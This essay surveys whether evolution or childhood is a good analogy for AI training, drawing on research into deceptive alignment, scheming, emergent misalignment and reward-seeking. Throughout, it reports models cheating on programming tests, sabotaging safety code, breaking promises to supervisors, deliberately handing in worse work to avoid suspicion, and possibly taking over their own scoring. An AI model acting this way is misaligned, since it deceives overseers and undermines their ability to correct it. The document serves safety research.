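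Byrnes argued against this comparison in 2021, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, where AGI means AI that is as generally capable as people. He broke the comparison into three claims: that an outer process, such as gradient descent, automatically searches for an inner program; that the outer process designs the inner program, so its human operators cannot say how that program works; and that the inner program is the finished intelligence, which can work without the outer process, just as a person can answer a hard question without having descendants first. Byrnes thought people were unlikely to build AGI in a way that fitted all three.

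He proposed instead that the genome corresponds to the code engineers write to build and train a network, and a lifetime corresponds to the training run. The engineers take the place of evolution.

| In biology | If evolution is the training run | If evolution is the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | People revising designs and rewards |
| The genome | The network's weights | The training code, including the reward |
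| Learning within a lifetime | What a model works out during one task | The training run |
| How an adult thinks and acts | How the model behaves during the task | How the trained model behaves |

Byrnes's main reason was practical. An automated search has to run each candidate program many times, so it suits programs that are quick to run but too complicated for a person to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms can take weeks to run on a supercomputer and rest on a few simple principles, so people write them. Byrnes allowed that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned a little as it read, but he doubted that such learning would be enough for AGI. Language models have since become far more capable, though their weights usually stay fixed during a task, which counts against this part of his forecast. This does not affect the mapping, because people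 still write the code that trains these models.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, defended a similar mapping in 2022. He argued that once you know a person's inborn rewards, way of learning and experiences, knowing about evolution gives you no further information about what that person will value. He gave about 60 per cent of his weight to evidence from human learning, 4 per cent to evidence from evolution and the rest to other sources, such as economics and machine learning. He later shifted much of this weight to results from machine learning.

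Pope also rejects the third step, that people trained in the ancestral environment and now operate in a modern one. In his view, each person is a new training run. A child who grows up near an ice-cream shop learns to like ice cream by eating it, while a child 50,000 years ago learned to like something else.

Developers who write a reward and then use it in conditions they did not foresee could teach a system something they did not want. Suppose evolution were an engineer who designed taste receptors for a world of fruit and honey and never revised them. Her design would work well until people invented cola, when the same receptors would begin to teach children something she would not have wanted. A trained system may also come to want something other than its reward, as Pope agrees people do. For example, you would probably not press a button that gave you the greatest possible reward but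 killed someone in your family.

If selection acted directly on whole brains, with no genome in between, evolution would be closer to gradient descent, because a change anywhere in an adult's wiring could spread if it improved results. It would still be uncertain whether good behaviour came from good motives, because selection would favour a brain for what it did, whatever its reasons. That objection to the argument therefore doesn't depend on the genome.

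Selective breeding is another possible analogy for AI training, because a breeder has an aim and influences who reproduces. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that a programme of breeding for friendliness, run carefully and continuously by the smartest of those who were already friendly, would plausibly break down only far beyond present human abilities. The essay *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* claims that gradient descent can instil complex concepts better than breeding can.

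### The differences one by one

None of these comparisons fits completely, as the table shows.

| | Natural selection | A human life | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which guide how a brain grows | Connections between neurons | The network's weights |
| Feedback | A few bits of information per generation | Surprises and rewards all day long | A correction for every word in pretraining, but often one score per attempt in reinforcement learning |
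| Whether the learner has the intended concept | No, nobody had the concept of fitness | Often not at first | Usually, by the time rewards begin |
| Who chooses the experiences | Nobody | Parents and the child | Developers |
| Who inspects and corrects | Nobody | Parents and teachers, going by behaviour | Developers, going by behaviour and to some extent by what happens inside the network |
| How rewards change | Slowly, over generations | Partly on an inherited schedule | When developers change them |

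Natural selection has to work through the small human genome, and in each generation it gets information only from who reproduces. If one in four of the young go on to breed, selection conveys at most 2 bits (log₂ 4) per generation in the simplest model. Sexual reproduction can raise this limit, but it stays far below the rate of gradient descent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a half-trained model still lacks 2 bits about each word it tries to predict. A batch of a million words then contains 2 million bits that the model could learn from.

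Everyone in the debate accepts this difference, but they disagree about what it implies. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it makes AIs less likely to be kind. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. A genome has no room for a complete guide to lying, and people had to look honest before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe, so it was simpler for evolution to make people who really were good friends. Gradient descent can instil an enormous number of conversational patterns in a model, so it can make the model act friendly even if it isn't a good friend.

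Evolution shapes brains through a narrow genome, while training acts directly on what a network has learned, as experience does on a brain. Pope thinks this difference makes AIs easier to shape. The genome's limited size may also be why people's inherited rewards are so crude. A few genes can encode a taste for sweetness, but they might not be able to encode an accurate measure of nourishment. This limit could then explain both human kindness and human fondness for cola, and it is hard to predict which effect would matter more if the limit were removed. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that gradient descent also has some bias towards simple solutions, though a weaker one than the genome imposes.

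Nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness while human desires were evolving. Pope calls this point extremely important, and it limits what the human case can prove. Suppose an optimist thinks that training a mind for something usually gives it that aim, provided it has the concept, and a pessimist thinks that it rarely does. Both expect people to lack the aim of spreading their genes, because people lacked the concept. If each gives that outcome a probability of 0.99, observing it leaves the odds between their views unchanged. If our ancestors had understood fitness all along, the optimist might have given the same outcome a probability of 0.2 and the pessimist 0.9, and observing it would have multiplied the odds in the pessimist's favour by 4.5.

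By contrast, a language model has usually learned a good deal about honesty and harm before developers start training it with rewards. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that understanding something does not mean caring about it. Just as a model can predict what drunk people will say without being drunk, it can predict what friendly people will say without being friendly. Experiments on trained models can test this more directly than comparisons with evolution can.

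A model may also have concepts that its developers would prefer it not to act on, such as the concept of training itself. No ancestral human could have faked high fitness to get through selection unchanged, but an AI that understood its training could behave well to avoid being changed by it. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, estimated a roughly 25 per cent chance that an AI would do this in order to gain power later, if it were goal-directed, somewhat more capable than people, aware of its situation and trained by standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks.

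He is concerned mainly because a very wide range of goals would give an AI a motive to do well in training, whereas only a narrow range would make it do well for the right reasons. He also gives two reasons for comfort. Before a model understands its situation, training penalises such goals whenever they reduce its reward, and a model that schemes must do extra reasoning, which may lower its performance. Evolution is not evidence for either side, because it never produced a creature that knew what selection favoured while selection was shaping its desires.

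There was no ice cream in the ancestral environment, so natural selection could not act against people who liked it too much. According to a summary of Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, AI researchers can look for behaviour they do not want and penalise it. MacAskill adds that developers can test an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it fail. They can also partly look inside it and train away a desire for power or for copies of itself, desires that natural selection strongly rewarded.

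The usual reply is that developers cannot test the situation that matters most. To learn how someone would behave as emperor of the galaxy, you would have to make them emperor, which is reckless, or convince them that they were, which is implausible. Giving a possibly disloyal general one battalion at a time doesn't help, because a general who means to rebel will wait for the whole army. This is also a serious problem for Christiano's breeding programme, since a breeder normally keeps control of the animals.

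How serious this problem is depends on whether power changes what an agent wants or only what it can do. Pope argues that a person who loves dogs would be very unlikely to rid the world of them if given great power. He concedes that the result depends on which person you choose, and that many people would harm themselves by recklessly altering their own minds. The general differs because he hid his aims from the start, so tests on battalions would be misleading about him, though they would be informative about an honest general.

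Looking inside the AI could help tell these cases apart, but the tools are limited. AI Frontiers reports that engineers know even less about how a model's weights produce its behaviour than geneticists know about how DNA produces a person's. A correction can also fail to generalise. An AI that loses reward for lying to an expert may learn not to lie at all, or only not to lie to experts.

Some human rewards change on an inherited schedule, as the sex drive does at puberty, regardless of what the person has learned. AI developers also change the training signal, from predicting text to producing good answers, but they can choose when. Carlsmith suggests, for example, testing a model more intensively with tempting situations before it understands that it is in training. Control over timing gives developers an advantage over both evolution and parents, though to use it they need to be able to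 tell what the model understands.

The situation after training is less reassuring. A person who moves to a new country keeps learning from rewards there, but a model's weights usually stay fixed after release, and it meets new situations with whatever it has already learned. So many models do have the contrast between training and use that Pope thinks people lack. If developers instead let models keep learning, as Byrnes expected for AGI, the reward would have to remain a good one in situations the models had never seen, which is Ev's problem again.

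### Long tasks with one score at the end

Pope has argued that AI developers would have to do something very strange to repeat what happened in human evolution. They would have to create a learner inside the training process whose reward did not include what they wanted, give it about a billion times as much learning as the outer process, and let it run without supervision. The factor of a billion comes from his estimate that a brain makes at least two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Natural selection makes one update per generation.

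Pope attributes the sudden growth of human abilities to culture. In most animals, what an individual learns dies with it. He estimates that once people could pass on even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, culture accumulated information about 100,000 times faster than genes did. Developers do not train billions of learners and then delete them, so he sees no reason to expect the same jump in AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* points out that Pope is arguing that the human case supports neither side, so it is not evidence for his own.

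Reinforcement learning over long tasks makes the comparison with evolution more plausible than it was when Pope wrote. Developers now train models to work through very long chains of reasoning before answering, and often reward only the outcome. If an attempt takes 10,000 steps and is graded pass or fail, training gets at most one bit of information from the grade and applies it to every step, good or bad. A worked example written by an expert would have supplied a correction at each step. During the attempt, the model may do a lot of searching, planning and revising that the grade does not reflect, as an animal does between birth and reproduction. This is a good reason to expect stranger results from training on outcomes than from training on examples.

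Training on outcomes resembles evolution only in part. Developers can read a model's reasoning and score it, whereas natural selection had no access to what an animal was thinking. Many researchers advise against scoring the reasoning, however, because a model might learn to write acceptable reasoning while acting for other reasons. In one respect, even this kind of training is more like one long life than many short ones, because a model keeps its weights between attempts, including whatever it learned about human values in pretraining, while every child starts again from a genome.

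Evolution and AI training also differ in how long feedback takes. One participant in the debate estimated that feedback from selection, measured by a person's grandchildren, takes about 50 years, while a large training run takes about five months. That ratio of 120 to 1 might shrink or disappear after adjusting for how fast AIs read and write. Another participant objected that a noticeable change in a species takes thousands of years, which makes the gap far larger. The size of the gap depends on whether one counts a single round of selection or enough rounds to build a trait.

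### Whether the human case adds anything

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, has asked whether the fact that people care about things other than their genes gives any reason for concern beyond a general point about training. That point, which doesn't depend on evolution, is that training only tests what a system does in certain situations, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour in them. For example, if developers reward an AI for truthful answers to questions whose answers they know, they might get an AI that is truthful, or one that lies whenever they cannot check.

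Garfinkel thinks the human case might even be mildly reassuring. He says it would probably be a more worrying sign of how AIs might generalise if people had cared only about maximising their inclusive fitness, because selection would then have produced creatures that pursued one aim to extremes.

Garfinkel takes violence as an example. On high estimates, the average ancestor may have killed about 0.25 people, so killing was sometimes rewarded, though random violence usually was not. Most people today find it very hard to kill and will give up a lot to avoid it. But this reluctance does not prevent all murder, a small minority hardly feel it, and it weakens when the method is unfamiliar, such as a drone instead of a rock. He gives evolution a B minus as a guide to whether rewarding non-violence would produce non-violent AIs.

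A correspondent answered that even this was too generous, because AIs will not grow up in anything like ancestral conditions. He agreed that the human case adds little once someone accepts the general point. It is still useful for arguing against people who think that the simplest goal consistent with training will be the intended one. He suggested studying language models instead, since researchers know far more about the text a model learned from than about the lives of early humans.

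*Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* offers another way to test whether the comparison is informative, by listing machine learning findings that the comparison would have predicted. For example, attackers who craft inputs to fool a network usually beat the defenders, and arms races are common in nature. These examples are suggestive, but people chose them after the results were known, so predictions made in advance would be stronger evidence.

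In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist gives the best argument for keeping the human case, which is that evolution is the only example of an outer process that has produced a general intelligence. The optimist replies that people train networks for very specific tasks all the time and get what they trained for. The pessimist's argument was stronger before language models could do a wide range of intellectual work. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that direct evidence about how today's many broadly capable trained systems generalise outweighs the comparison with evolution. That seems right for the kinds of AI that already exist, but neither source of evidence is direct for AIs far more capable than people.

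### Raising a model like a child

Pope prefers childhood as a guide partly because it provides much more evidence. Humans evolved once, in conditions that nobody can now observe, but billions of people have grown up, and psychologists can study children as they learn. Children and neural networks also both have very many connections that experience adjusts directly.

However, the billions of cases are less varied than they seem, because nearly all of these people had similar inborn rewards. One of Pope's critics asked him to imagine a snake with human intelligence that grows up in human society and goes to school. Pope agreed that it would probably value very different things, since it would not have human reward circuits. So we can learn from childhood how a human upbringing affects a learner with human drives, but we can't easily separate the effect of the upbringing from that of the drives.

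Yudkowsky and Soares develop this point in *Human Values Are Contingent*, another supplement to their book. If you see someone drop a rock on their toe, you may wince. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that early humans predicted one another by using their own brains as a model, and that this imitation was never fully separate from their own feelings. An AI has no toes and no pain, and it does not begin with a brain like the ones it is trying to predict, so it has to learn about people from the outside. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody can simply raise an AI like a child, because human culture has the effects it does only on human brains. They add that even in people, concern for all of humanity may have depended on particular events, such as the spread of a religion that taught that all souls are equal before God.

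They say their account of empathy is a guess, and it resembles Byrnes's proposal that the brain uses its concept of its own pain to recognise pain in others. If either is right, a child is born with much of what it needs to care about people, while a model starts training without it. The Bucharest study of children in institutions shows that children need more than these drives, but every child in that study had them.

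The opposite view begins with the text that models learn from. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) proposes that human values are mainly concepts in language, which people learn by association and without reward, and that low-level rewards then connect these concepts to behaviour. If so, a model that has read a large part of what people have written about loyalty and cruelty has acquired most of the same concepts. It lacks the rewards that would connect them to its behaviour, but post-training might supply a substitute. The essay warns that it goes well beyond the scientific evidence and is almost certainly wrong in many details.

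Toddlers help people before they can say much about helping, and a baby can be attached to its mother without knowing the word "mother". This suggests that at least some human values begin with drives and only later become concepts in language. A model acquires the concepts first, so its training text may supply what a child takes ten years to learn but not what the child had at birth.

Lacking human drives might also be an advantage. *The Selfish Machine* reports that some optimists expect AIs to be free of selfishness and the hunger for dominance because natural selection did not shape them. Nobody needs to build jealousy into an AI, but people write about jealousy and domination, so a model learns these concepts along with kinder ones. Carlsmith's argument also applies to an AI with no inherited wish to dominate, because power is useful for many other goals.

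Parents and children also have the advantage of understanding each other. Most children eventually grasp what adults mean by praise. Gradient descent, by contrast, strengthens whatever produced a high score, whether or not the grader meant to encourage it. A model that already understands people might generalise as its graders intended, but the method does not guarantee this.

Even with these advantages, parents get mixed results, and siblings from the same home can grow up with quite different values. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this variety as a bad sign for engineers, who need the same result every time. Unlike parents, developers can make identical copies, so a company that trained a model with good values could use it everywhere. Any flaw its tests had missed would also be in every copy.

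## How goals attach to existing concepts in language models

In 2023 the AI safety writer David Wheaton argued that one widely feared failure of AI training is very unlikely because a language model learns what its trainers want before it has goals of its own.

### Wheaton's argument

*Deceptive alignment* is a failure in which a model acquires an aim that differs from the one its trainers intend, realises that it is in training, and cooperates so that training will not change its aim. When oversight weakens, it pursues the aim openly. Wheaton estimated a less than 1 per cent chance that this would arise by default in AI powerful enough to transform society.

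To deceive its trainers in this way, a model needs goals about the outside world that extend beyond its current stretch of training. It also has to understand what its trainers want, or it could not appear to comply. And it needs *situational awareness*, which here means knowing that it is a model in training and how its behaviour affects the changes to its weights. Wheaton's argument depends on when each property appears.

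Language models learn concepts early, during pretraining. To predict text about employees carrying out instructions, or doctors refusing to harm patients, a model needs concepts of following directions and of ethics. Pretraining does not reward long-term goals, because it scores each predicted word separately, and a model gains nothing by doing worse on one word to do better on a later one.

Wheaton adds that gradient descent makes small changes and favours those that help immediately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefit of deception during training is s × g, where s is the model's situational awareness and g is how far ahead its goals reach. If both are 0, raising only one to 0.1 brings no benefit. Raising both to 0.1 would bring a benefit of 0.01, but gradient descent measures the effect of each change separately, so this benefit doesn't lead it to raise either.

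Post-training then rewards the model for following directions within ethical limits. Wheaton expects that the easiest way for the model to improve is to connect its behaviour to the concept it already has, because building a separate proxy would take extra work for no extra reward.

A model may aim at what its trainers want but have a flawed idea of what that is. Such a model cannot be faking, because it has no better idea of their wishes to imitate. When the flaw lowers its reward, training corrects the idea, and the goal improves with it. By contrast, a model that aims to make paperclips can learn more and more about its trainers' wishes without changing its aim, because paperclips and those wishes are separate concepts.

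Wheaton expects long-term goals to develop last, since developers start with short tasks. A model may therefore have a mistaken goal for a while, and understand the right one well, but lack the foresight to pretend to have the right one. During that time, any training example on which the two goals lead to different actions will push the mistaken goal towards the right one. Wheaton thinks such examples must exist, because a model that changes its behaviour to avoid correction must encounter cases where acting on its real goal would have led to correction.

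### Objections to the argument

One critic replied that the part of a model that predicts the world can represent a goal perfectly while the part that chooses between plans does not use it. Wheaton's defenders accept the distinction but claim that training will connect the two parts if it includes examples that distinguish the intended goal from its rivals. Experiments can test this claim about what gradient descent learns most easily.

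Pretraining text also contains plenty of human deception and ambition. A model that has learned what it means to help someone has also learned what it means to flatter a boss, hide a motive or seize power, and training could connect its behaviour to any of these concepts. Seeming helpful is as available a goal as being helpful, and graders who cannot check an answer reward both equally.

Another commenter pointed out that graders make predictable mistakes, because their biases and dogmas sometimes lead them to reward a falsehood and penalise the truth. A model that knows this from its reading could learn to aim at high ratings from these particular graders, or even at the number the computer records. Wheaton accepts that such models could be manipulative and dangerous, but leaves them out of the estimate because they are not hiding a separate aim.

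Wheaton could not think of a proxy, apart from reward itself, that would match "follow directions within ethical limits" across varied training. That exception matters because pleasing the grader is such a proxy, and it earns more reward than the intended goal wherever the grader is wrong.

The same commenter asked how good the model's early understanding has to be. A young model might aim at "what my trainers want, whatever that turns out to mean", and its goal would then improve as it learns. Or it might aim at its crude first version of the idea and keep that version, which would be a proxy like any other. Wheaton thinks the first is more likely, because a model that cannot tell its own idea from the trainers' has no reason to preserve the old one. Children offer some support for this. Their idea of wrongdoing shifts from the damage someone causes to what they intended, and their disapproval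 shifts with it. However, children keep learning among people who already have the mature idea, while a released model's weights usually stay fixed.

The commenter also applied the argument to people. If a learner that understands reward before it has firm goals tends to pursue reward, then small children whose parents teach them about the brain's reward circuits should grow into adults who live to stimulate those circuits. That seems unlikely. Wheaton answered that gradient descent is a poor guide to human learning, since people sometimes change their values after reading a philosophical argument. The reply is reasonable, but it means that childhood can't provide much support for Wheaton's view either.

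### Text about AI

Wheaton assumed that very little pretraining text would tell a model about its own situation. That is less true now. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that a word filter flagged 9.3 per cent of a pretraining collection as discussing AI or hostile non-human minds. The paper investigates whether a model that reads so much about badly behaved AI comes to expect the same of itself.

Researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same kind of text without the material that a filter had flagged. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented articles, stories and lectures, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The AI systems in this invented material behaved badly when the stakes were high in one version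 and well in the other.

The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated values or, secretly, to the model's own. Articles and similar sources supplied 2,671 of the scenarios, and the invented documents covered situations like these. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and no invented document matched them. The table gives the percentage of bad choices before any post-training.

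| What the model read | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Text without discussion of AI | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model that read ordinary text did little better than chance. The fall to 9 per cent is far too large to come from guessing, and the textbook figure shows that the improvement carried over to situations the invented documents had not covered. Adding good examples also had a much larger effect than removing bad ones.

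All four versions then went through the same post-training. When the experimenters also instructed them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose badly 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the one that had read ordinary text. The gap between the two shrank from 36 points before post-training to 25 after it. Some of the benefit was lost during post-training, possibly because its safety examples were mostly about users asking for dangerous or abusive content, rather than AI systems seeking power.

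The timing of the documents mattered less than one might expect. When the experimenters added them only in the last 1 per cent of base training, the model made bad choices 15.2 per cent of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2 per cent when they spread ten times as many documents over the whole of training. Before post-training, the late documents had the larger effect. Unlike a chick, the model seems to have no early sensitive period for this kind of learning, at least within base training.

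The version trained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices after post-training than the version trained on ordinary text. This may be because post-training can target a behaviour more easily once the model represents it clearly. If so, learning about deception from text is not harmful in itself, and might even help. This fits Wheaton's view that having the concepts first is useful.

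The experiment measures which of two options a model predicts an AI assistant would choose in a single question. A model this small cannot carry out long tasks, and the post-training did not include the kind of reinforcement learning that developers now use to teach reasoning. Pretraining was also too expensive to repeat for each version with different random starting points. The results are still good evidence that pretraining leaves a model with expectations about how an AI behaves, as well as neutral concepts, and that ordinary post-training does not erase those expectations.

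### A narrow lesson with wide effects

If training connects behaviour to concepts that a model already has, then a narrow lesson could have broad effects, depending on which concept it reaches. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found an example by accident. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 further examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with security holes, without any warning. They then asked it open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were malicious or hostile to people, whereas the original model gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions that they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. They called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

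They also trained a model on examples in which the user asks for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but the model rarely misbehaved elsewhere. Training on secure code did no harm either, so further training does not by itself undo a model's good behaviour.

One explanation is that the model treats the examples as evidence about which character it should play. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a helpful expert would give a customer code with a hidden security hole in 2 per cent of cases and a malicious expert would do so in 40 per cent. Each example of such code then multiplies the odds that the character is malicious by 20. If those odds start at 1 to 10,000, four examples raise them to 16 to 1. If the user asked for insecure code, both characters would supply it, so the examples leave the odds unchanged.

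Work at OpenAI in 2025 supports this account. Miles Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Boosting it made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it in a misaligned model reduced the misbehaviour. Training the misaligned model on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. But the character account doesn't fully explain why the model moved so far towards malice, because a careless programmer would also write insecure code, and careless programmers are presumably more common in text than malicious ones.

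Anna Soligo and colleagues offered another explanation, that broad badness is easier to learn. They trained models on bad medical advice, and the bad behaviour spread to other subjects. To produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changes in its behaviour elsewhere. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model became broadly bad. The broad solution fitted the examples better for the same size of change to the weights. The two explanations are compatible, because a model's existing compact representation of a general character may make that character easy to learn.

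Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. In late 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks like those the company uses in training. The model began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging code for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The success of this technique, called inoculation prompting, is strong evidence that the wider effect depends on what cheating implies about the model. It is not a complete remedy, and the documents about well-behaved AI that worked well in pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment.

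Good behaviour may spread in a similar way. OpenAI researchers rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations, and reported broad improvements on tests outside the training. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models and their own data. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, improved on subjects outside its training and resisted prompts that asked it to play a harmful character. The results were much weaker on other models, perhaps because these already behaved better or because the synthetic training data was not good enough.

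### Testing whether a model aims at its grader

Good scores cannot show whether a model is trying to do what its developers intend or what its grader rewards, because the two usually coincide. The grader is usually an automatic process that scores the model's answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two aims by changing what a model believes about its grader.

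Højmark and colleagues' test follows the same logic as the devaluation test for rats, but it changes a model's belief about what earns reward instead of the value of a food. They change the belief using documents unrelated to the test, then check whether the model behaves differently. If it does, it must have been representing the grader. A model can also collect a lot of reward through habits that involve no idea of a grader, and the test would not count that as reward-seeking.

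Højmark and colleagues wrote thousands of articles, memos and transcripts describing a world in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and another authority prefers the opposite. For instance, the grader might like double quotation marks and users single ones. A second set of documents reversed the preferences. The documents did not describe what AI models do, so a model could not simply copy behaviour from them. The researchers chose this indirect method because a capable model might not believe such odd claims in its instructions, or might recognise them as a test.

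Changing the belief about the grader alone did not work. A model that wanted to please users could infer that users share the grader's taste, and change its style for their sake. This is why each set of documents puts two authorities in conflict. For a style f, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − logit R(grader wants the opposite, users want f)

where R is the share of programs written in style f, and logit R is the logarithm of the odds, ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Using odds stops a style that is already very common or very rare from hiding a change.

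Højmark and colleagues first tested the measure on models that they had trained to please the grader, users or the company's leaders. It identified the right authority each time on a set of short programming tasks. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that rewarded ability and included no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, the later versions sided more with the grader. Comparisons that left out the grader, such as users against European law, changed comparatively little, which suggests that the later versions were not simply making more use of everything they had read in the documents.

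In the most worrying test, the model promises a supervisor that it will be honest, then finds that it can complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time after reading that the grader rewards completed tasks and the company's leaders prefer honesty, and 9 per cent of the time after reading the reverse. An early version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. The gap between the two conditions, measured in log-odds, grew from about 0.75 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one.

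In a separate experiment, training an open OpenAI model to cheat on programming tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results do not refute Wheaton. The o3 run did not try to teach honesty, so it shows what rewarding a model for ability can do before developers train it toward anything else. But the model had certainly read about honesty in pretraining, and that was not enough to make it keep its promise. Højmark and colleagues say that the results apply only to tasks like those they tested, since a model may think about graders while programming but not while chatting.

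The effect may also not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The study was a course project, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in too many ways to identify why the results differed. One possible reason is the amount and variety of its training.

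### How traits spread during training

Biologists have a formula for how any trait changes under selection, and AI researchers have begun to borrow it. The American George Price published it in 1970. Leaving out a term for changes between parent and offspring, it states that

change in the average of a trait = covariance of fitness and trait / average fitness

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem, earning a reward of 1 for each correct attempt and 0 for each incorrect one. Four attempts open with a compliment to the user, and three of those are correct. Three of the other six are also correct, so the average reward is 0.6. The covariance between compliments and reward is 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.06, and dividing it by the average reward gives 0.1. If training copied the attempts in proportion to their reward, the share with compliments would therefore rise from 40 to 50 per cent, even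 though the reward depended only on correctness.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this in a toy model. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but actions also had a second trait. This trait became more common when it was correlated with high quality and rarer when it was correlated with low quality. The formula tracked these changes closely. A trait that appeared in no attempt could not spread, just as selection cannot favour a gene variant that nobody carries. The experimenters then tried the formula on small language models.

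Motives can spread in the same way. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a motive as a pattern in the model that favours actions expected to lead to a particular result. A pattern becomes more common the more it causes behaviour that gets it selected. This description does not assume that the model contains a separate part for each motive. In *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) explains that rewarding an action strengthens whatever motive produced it, at the expense of other motives the model might have acted on in that situation. Inoculation prompting presumably works by changing which motive leads to cheating, but Puria warns that researchers cannot yet predict the effects of such methods well.

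*Physics of RL* uses another toy model to examine when a motive like pleasing the grader should win out over narrower habits. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts. If these are spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind gets 1,000 chances to earn reward. If they are spread over 1,000 kinds, it gets 10. Pleasing the grader can earn reward on every task, so it has 10,000 chances either way. More varied training should therefore favour it, and the rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs to take over.

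Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organisations, turns this reasoning into Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common. They have checked it against real training runs. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. Measuring these pressures is more useful than verbal arguments alone because it can show which part of the training is responsible.

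The intended aim also works across many tasks, so variety alone cannot explain why pleasing the grader would beat it. The advantage comes from the grader's mistakes. Suppose the grader rewards the wrong answer in 2 per cent of cases, a reward-seeking model always earns the reward, and a model with the intended aim earns it 98 per cent of the time. If training copied attempts in proportion to reward, reward-seeking would grow from 1 per cent of attempts to half in about 227 rounds, by the same arithmetic as for a gene. With a perfect grader, it would have no advantage and would not spread this way. Thinking about the grader also takes effort, which could cancel an advantage this small.

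Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* shows, in a simple model, that motives already common when heavy reinforcement learning begins can grow faster because the model acts on them more often. Geodesic, the research group behind the experiment with documents about AI, therefore concentrates on shaping a model's behaviour before that stage. If developers make the intended aim common early on, reward-seeking may get few chances to grow. This is a weaker, more testable form of Wheaton's argument, since it depends on how common the right aim is at the start and not just on whether the model understands it.

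### When the criterion can become the goal

Natural selection could not make people want inclusive fitness because nobody had the concept. A language model can learn about reinforcement learning, infer that something is scoring its answers, and predict what will score well. Because the model can represent the selection criterion, training can attach a goal to that criterion.

Models already reason about their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Models can also reason this way without writing it down. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the task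 nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. When researchers weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the representation was influencing what the model did.

Reward is only one version of the criterion. *Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a family of possible motives, all aimed at some part of being selected. A model could care about its score, or about whether training reinforces its behaviour. Redwood considers it far from certain that such motives will arise, but its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* finds something like them in current models. These models sometimes write programs that pass only the tests they expect, or play down problems in their work.

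Already having a concept of the training criterion could be an advantage. A creature that wanted fitness itself would not have been fooled by sucralose. A model that aims at its grader's approval will adjust when the grader changes its standards, so developers who keep good graders in place can keep correcting it. If the model wants approval as an end in itself, it also has no hidden goal to protect.

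The main disadvantage is that a grader is only a proxy for what its developers care about, and a model that pursues the grader's approval will exploit any difference between the two. The model may also behave unpredictably when there is no grader, because its goal then gives it no guidance. In an extreme case, it might try to take control of the scoring, much as the agents in Ring and Orseau's argument would use a delusion box.

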